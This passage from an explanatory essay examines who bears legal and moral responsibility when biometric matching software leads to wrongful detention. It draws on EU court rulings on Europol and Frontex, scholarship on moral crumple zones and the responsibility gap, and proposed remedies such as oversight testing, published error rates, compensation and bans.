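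#### Kočner: no need to prove which body was at fault

Sam may not be able to find out which authority made the mistake. In *Kočner v Europol*, the CJEU held that a claimant doesn't have to show this when the harm arises from Europol and a member state working together. Slovak investigators had asked Europol to extract data from two phones allegedly belonging to Marian Kočner, and intimate messages from them later appeared in the press. He couldn't show whether Europol or Slovakia was responsible for the leak.

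According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the ruling, *Data processing* (2024), Kočner had to prove only that unlawful processing during the cooperation had harmed him. He could then claim full compensation from either of the cooperating bodies and leave them to settle final responsibility between themselves. He had asked for €100,000 and received €2,000.

Sam could rely on the ruling if Europol and a national police force had exchanged the fingerprints that led to his detention. It probably wouldn't help him with an ordinary alert that one country entered and another used, because the ruling depends on rules specific to Europol. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since described this kind of joint liability as a departure from the general principles of EU liability. Sam would also have to prove that the processing was unlawful, and a false match alone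 doesn't prove that.

#### Frontex: support can carry duties too

Frontex, the EU's border agency, has made an argument similar to the supplier's. In October 2016, it coordinated a return operation that took a family of six Syrian Kurds from Greece to Türkiye, although they had said they wanted to apply for asylum. The family sued, but the General Court, a lower EU court, dismissed their claim because Greece made the decisions and Frontex only provided technical and operational support.

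In December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely overturned that judgment. Its *Joint return operations* (2025) explains that Frontex must verify that every person on a joint return operation has an enforceable written return decision. Frontex doesn't have to review whether the decision is right, so the check leaves Greece's powers intact. Greece had sent Frontex only a list of people who hadn't applied for asylum. The CJEU also ruled that Greece's liability for violations during the flight doesn't automatically exclude Frontex's.

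Sam could cite this ruling against any public body that says it merely supports someone else's decision. It would help him less against a private supplier, because the ruling relies on duties to protect fundamental rights that EU law imposes on Frontex. A breach of those duties makes Frontex liable only if it was the determining cause of the damage, and the CJEU left the General Court to decide whether it was. The CJEU didn't rule on joint liability with Greece, because the family had raised the point too late.

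The CJEU held that Frontex must check that a return decision exists, but did not specify how carefully it must check that the passenger is the person named in it, or whether it may presume that documents from member states are correct. If a state put Peter Sean Brown on a flight under a valid return decision for Peter Davis Brown, Frontex could argue that it had done its duty.

A second ruling on the same day may help people who can't get the evidence. Alaa Hamoudi, a Syrian, alleges that he was turned back at the Greek sea border while Frontex was patrolling nearby, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice guarantees right to effective legal protection of a migrant*. The official summary of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Alaa Hamoudi v European Border and Coast Guard Agency* (2025) refers to prima facie evidence, which is enough to support a claim at first sight, and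 to the General Court's duty to investigate. By analogy, Sam could describe his detention and ask a court to obtain the search records from the agency that holds them. However, a court might expect more evidence from someone detained at an airport, because a pushback at sea is unusually hard to prove.

In *Frontex before the EU Courts*, Kunst (2026) regards the two judgments as a significant clarification of Frontex's responsibility. Neither judgment ordered Frontex to pay anything, and both cases went back to the General Court.

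## Does the human decision protect people or shift the blame?

When a wrong match leads to detention, suppliers, database owners and agencies can all blame the officer who made the final decision. Some researchers argue that this is the main effect of the officer's decision. They have a good case when the match is to a lookalike who would fool a careful officer. Their case is weaker for the best-documented detentions, where officials could have found the mistake with a telephone call, and it doesn't quite fit US federal agents, who are rarely held legally responsible.

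### The critics' argument

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied how people assign blame after accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator who had little control over a system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators were misled when they inferred it from the level in another tank. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

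Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. He adds that the policies let governments and suppliers praise the software for outperforming people and, when it fails, blame the person who was supposed to check it. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, all three companies behind the face recognition system blamed its human operators. The police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. According to Green, the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

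*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into this trap when they add a person to correct a weakness they see in software without asking whether the person can correct it.

Together, these works suggest the following argument:

1. Responsibility for a wrongful detention should rest on whoever could have prevented it.
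2. An officer who receives a false match often can't tell that it is false.
3. The sign-off makes the detention that officer's decision anyway.
4. The sign-off therefore puts responsibility on someone who often couldn't have prevented the mistake.
5. Blaming the officer excuses the people who chose the software, the threshold and the database.

Few people would dispute that signing off makes the decision the officer's, since the officer's act has the legal effect. The rest of the argument depends on what the officer could have done and who actually takes the blame.

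### Could the officer have prevented the mistake?

Crootof and colleagues accept that an operator who has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision can fairly be held responsible. The agent who scanned M.J.M.A. in Oregon had the power to release her, and two conflicting results gave him good reason to doubt the app. But he had no match score, and his team had an arrest target. He seems partly responsible, though less so than an agent with better information and no target would be.

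An operator can be expected both to use their own judgment and to follow the software. Crootof and colleagues give the example of US doctors who must consult software that scores a patient's risk of misusing opioids. The company that makes the software insists that the score doesn't replace the doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution. An agent who releases somebody the app has linked to a deportation order may face a milder version of this problem.

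Managers usually have more control than officers over how often lookalikes are wrongly matched, because managers set the match threshold. A strict threshold can let through far fewer false matches than a human reviewer would, so it can protect more people than the officer can, although it also misses more wanted people.

Wrong records are different. A simple enquiry would have revealed the mistake in the cases of Peter Sean Brown, Davino Watson and Ahmad A., so it's hard to argue that officials couldn't have prevented it.

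People in other public services sometimes catch a computer's mistakes too. *Fault Lines* (2026), which draws on interviews about AI in the UK public sector, describes a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found, when she read the summary, that it was about something completely different. She presumably knew the case, whereas an officer who scans a stranger often has nothing to compare the result with. Officers could check results better if they had a file, a telephone number and time to use them.

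These examples also show that several people could often have prevented the same detention, so blame doesn't have to go to only one of them. Green agrees that operators shouldn't be completely immune, but thinks their accountability should depend on whether the agency should have used the software at all and whether it could reasonably expect operators to catch the software's errors.

### Who actually takes the blame

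Elish doesn't think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't have known about the fault, that investigators had months to find it before the accidents became public, and that the machine had not performed as designed.

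A false match fits the idea of a moral crumple zone better than the Therac-25 accidents did, because software that returns a false match may be working as designed. Any useful match threshold allows some false matches. The supplier can therefore say that nothing was broken, and the officer then appears to be the only part of the system that failed.

The crumple zone comparison works less well in US immigration enforcement, because federal officers have strong protection from lawsuits and so may not absorb the impact. The government often escapes liability as well. The impact seems to have fallen on Davino Watson, who lost three and a half years and received nothing, while no court held an individual officer liable. Elish says the concept concerns public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, so an immune officer could still be blamed in the press. But even the judges who ruled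 against Watson criticised the government's investigation rather than any one officer's.

Elish's account fits local police better. Angela Lipps is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). ID Tech reports that the Kentucky detective who arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio has so far failed to get immunity. But blaming an officer doesn't necessarily excuse the employer. Detroit disciplined its detective, but it also compensated Williams and changed its rules on face recognition. In England and Germany, the state normally pays the compensation, regardless of who made the mistake. The claim that the human sign-off excuses those who chose the system is therefore most convincing where the law protects both the officer and the agency.

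The sign-off also gives a court somebody to question. The public knows about the two wrong names in Oregon, the missing score and the arrest target because an agent had to testify. He could explain why he made the arrest, but not why the app returned a woman called Maria. Software can't be questioned under oath, and its supplier may refuse to discuss how it works, as SCHUFA did. Crootof and colleagues recognise that people can justify decisions in ways that software often can't, but warn that these justifications may be little more than rationalisations after the event.

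### Would people be safer without the officer?

Whether an officer protects people depends on what the agency would do otherwise. Suppose that software produces 100 false matches a year and that officers reject 79 of them, as the volunteers did at the strict threshold:

| What the agency does | People wrongly detained because of the software |
|---|---|
| Detains everyone the software matches | 100 |
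| Has an officer check each match | 21 |
| Doesn't use the software | 0 |

The officers save 79 people from wrongful detention if the agency would use the software anyway, but their presence makes 21 wrongful detentions possible if the law would forbid the software without them. Green's criticism is mainly about the second situation, since he believes a promise of human oversight persuades governments to adopt software they would otherwise reject. Officers without the software would still confuse people with similar names or descriptions, so the last row isn't the total number of wrongful detentions.

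Green doesn't want to remove the officer and let the software decide. Crootof and colleagues give another reason to be careful about doing so, which is that people are slow, and this can limit how many others a system affects. The number of detainers ICE issued rose sharply as it automated the process, which suggests that a system may affect more people without that limit.

But an agency can make up for the slowness of individual officers by sending more of them. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that the government deployed thousands of ICE and CBP agents in Minnesota in early 2026, and that they used the Mobile Fortify app throughout the campaign. An agent can reject a match but doesn't decide how many colleagues receive the app. The article cites the City of Minneapolis's estimate of 4,000 arrests, though this doesn't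 show how many involved a scan.

*How AI can Learn from the Law* (Cohen, Babic and Gerke, 2023) proposes that human experts review an algorithm's decision only on appeal. This could save a lot of effort where mistakes are easy to reverse. It would be a poor substitute for an officer's check before detention, because the detainee would have to appeal from a cell. When Brown called the number for prisoners who say they are citizens, he never reached anyone. But an appeal would be a useful addition to the officer's check, since it gives the reviewer a reason to ask who the person is and to hear the answer.

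### Is anyone in control of the system?

The critics say that blame falls on the wrong person, but an older worry is that there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over what it does. A machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could predict, so it may be unfair to blame either of them. He called this the responsibility gap. One of his examples is a vehicle on Mars that learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole.

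Matthias considered having a human expert check the machine's results and take responsibility for them. He rejected this for software that diagnoses lung cancer, because it was meant for places without an expert. A border agency does have officers available to sign off on a match, but Matthias also argued that operators with less control bear less responsibility. By that reasoning, signing a form can't make an officer responsible for a match the officer had no real chance to check.

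An ordinary false match probably isn't a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. Suppliers usually fix the algorithm before an agency uses it, and testers can measure how often it wrongly matches two people. Nobody can predict which two people it will wrongly match next, but managers know that it will happen, and they decide who gets the app and what a match allows an agent to do. Matthias thought that error statistics couldn't settle who was responsible, because they don't guarantee that the machine will work in a particular case, but this seems too strict. An airline that knew one in every thousand of its flights would crash would be responsible for the crashes, even if it couldn't predict which flights.

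The more common problem is a liability gap, where someone had enough control to be responsible but the law doesn't hold them liable. Matthias's later views are broadly similar. The Irish Times (2023) reports that he thinks closing the gap means tackling large companies such as Google and Apple.

#### Meaningful human control and the officer with a phone

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of meaningful human control, mainly with autonomous weapons in mind. They argue that it isn't enough for a person to be present, or to press a button whenever a light comes on. Their account has two conditions:

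- **Tracking:** the whole system, including its human operators, must respond to the relevant facts and moral reasons. If these were different, the system would act differently.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects.

To test the tracking condition, suppose an officer scans a woman's face and the phone shows one name, which belongs to someone else. Would the officer still detain her? If the officer compares her fingerprints with the record and releases her when they differ, the decision tracks who she is. If the officer follows the rule that ICE officials reportedly described to lawmakers, under which a match can outweigh a birth certificate, the officer would still make the decision, but showing the certificate, the evidence that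 matters most, would not change it.

On this account, a system can be under human control and still serve bad aims. If managers mainly want more arrests and the system delivers them, it may track the managers' reasons very well. The managers would then be responsible for the arrests, whether or not the arrests were right.

The officer probably doesn't know the app's threshold or how often it fails with street photographs. The tracing condition can still be met if somebody else has the necessary understanding, but that understanding may be split between people. A supplier's engineer may know the error rate without knowing that a match can lead to detention, while an enforcement manager knows about the detention but believes that matches are definitive. In that case nobody satisfies the whole condition, even if the officer signs the decision.

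Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also hold that operators should find out in advance whether a system lets them do their duty, and that designers should make this possible. An officer who learns in training that the phone will show a name but no score could ask how to verify the name. If the agency provides no way to verify it, most of the responsibility for a resulting mistake returns to the agency.

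Barring officers from detaining anyone on a face match until the fingerprints also match would improve the system. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a dilemma in which restrictions like this may make a system safer but also reduce the overseer's control, and therefore the moral responsibility that was the reason for having an overseer. Someone at risk of wrongful detention is fairly clearly better off with a fingerprint check that releases them than with an officer who is fully responsible for locking them up.

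### Comparing the remedies

#### Proof in advance that the check works

Green wants an agency to justify a system in writing before using it and to provide evidence that its staff can oversee it. Researchers would test how well people work with the software, first with members of the public and then with the agency's own staff. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get council approval before using surveillance technology. If something later went wrong, the people who approved the system would have to explain why.

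Green also asks how much individual discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. Where little discretion is needed and the software is trustworthy, he would let the software make most or all of the decisions, since too much human involvement could make the results worse. Comparing two sets of fingerprints needs little discretion, while deciding whether to detain someone needs a lot, so his approach could leave the comparison to the software and keep an officer for the detention decision.

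Crootof and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify whether human oversight protects something as vague as fairness or dignity. This is less of a problem for identity matches, because researchers can plant a false match and see whether the officer rejects it. A more serious problem is that officers may behave differently in a test. The police at Geldern noticed that Ahmad A.'s records conflicted and jailed him anyway, so they might have passed a test of spotting such conflicts. A useful test would have to run during ordinary shifts and measure whom officers release.

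This remedy has rarely been tried. Green found that existing policies didn't require agencies to test people and software together before use. The experiment with Sydney passport officers shows that such a test is practical, and it revealed a weakness that the officers still had after years of service.

#### Publishing override and error rates

An agency could publish how often its officers reject matches and how many accepted matches turn out to be wrong. Courts have found such figures useful when they could get them. The EU's highest court relied on the error rate of passenger alerts when it set standards for human review, and the *Gonzalez* trial revealed how many detainers ICE had lifted.

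The override rate can be misleading on its own. Green cites evidence that people often override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 matches are false. Officers who made no mistakes would reject only those 50, an override rate of 5%. Officers who rejected 50 matches at random would have the same rate but catch only two or three of the false ones. A published target would make the rate more misleading, because officers could meet it by rejecting any matches.

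Error rates have the opposite problem, since an agency that doesn't check for mistakes will report few of them. Publishing the results of tests with planted false matches would help with both, because the agency would already know which matches were false.

#### No-fault compensation

The state could compensate everyone it detains because of mistaken identity, without requiring them to prove fault. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of some accidents that are no one's fault, through taxes and insurance. The English law of false imprisonment and the German courts' use of Article 5(5) come fairly close to no-fault compensation for unlawful detention. A no-fault scheme could also cover people lawfully detained on an officer's reasonable but mistaken suspicion.

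An agency might treat compensation as a cheaper alternative to checking matches. Davino Watson's original award was $82,500 for 27 days, or about $3,056 a day. If one in every 1,000 accepted matches led to a day of wrongful detention, compensation at that rate would cost about $3 per match, and even a few minutes of an officer's time could cost more. If 6% of accepted matches did, compensation would cost about $183 per match, far more than a telephone call to check. Compensation therefore gives agencies the least reason to check when mistakes are rare, and almost none if the money comes from somebody else's budget.

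The British figures are weak evidence on whether having to pay compensation prevents unlawful detention. The Home Office has paid it in hundreds of cases a year, so the payments clearly don't prevent all such detentions, but there might have been more without them.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), a paper about AI agents, recommends strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, and places responsibility entirely on the humans who configure the system. *Humans Outside the Loop* would also shift liability away from the people who work with an AI system's output, partly because contracts currently distance the companies that create AI products from the harm. Shifting liability this way seems fair if a loose threshold caused the detention. It would be less fair to hold the supplier of an accurate fingerprint search liable for ICE ignoring its own note about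 two men called Peter Brown.

#### Banning the use

Green argues that governments should ban police face recognition altogether, as several US jurisdictions had done by the time he wrote. He thinks even accurate software with an effective human check would violate civil liberties and expand surveillance. A ban would also prevent wrongful detentions that start with a face search, however well officers compare faces.

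A ban on face recognition would not prevent mistakes that start in other ways. The technology played no known part in the detention of Brown, Watson, Ahmad A. or Khaled El-Masri. Without it, officers would still search for names and fingerprints, and might rely more on a person's appearance or accent. They would also lose a quick way to clear some people, like the Chicago man whom agents released after a scan. The effect of a ban would be difficult to measure, because so few wrongful arrests become public that a city might go years without a known case, with or without a ban.

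A narrower ban could prohibit face searches to identify unknown people in the street while still allowing officers to compare travellers with their own passports. Officers would lose some chances to find wanted people, but the ban would protect people who aren't in the database, for whom any match would be wrong.
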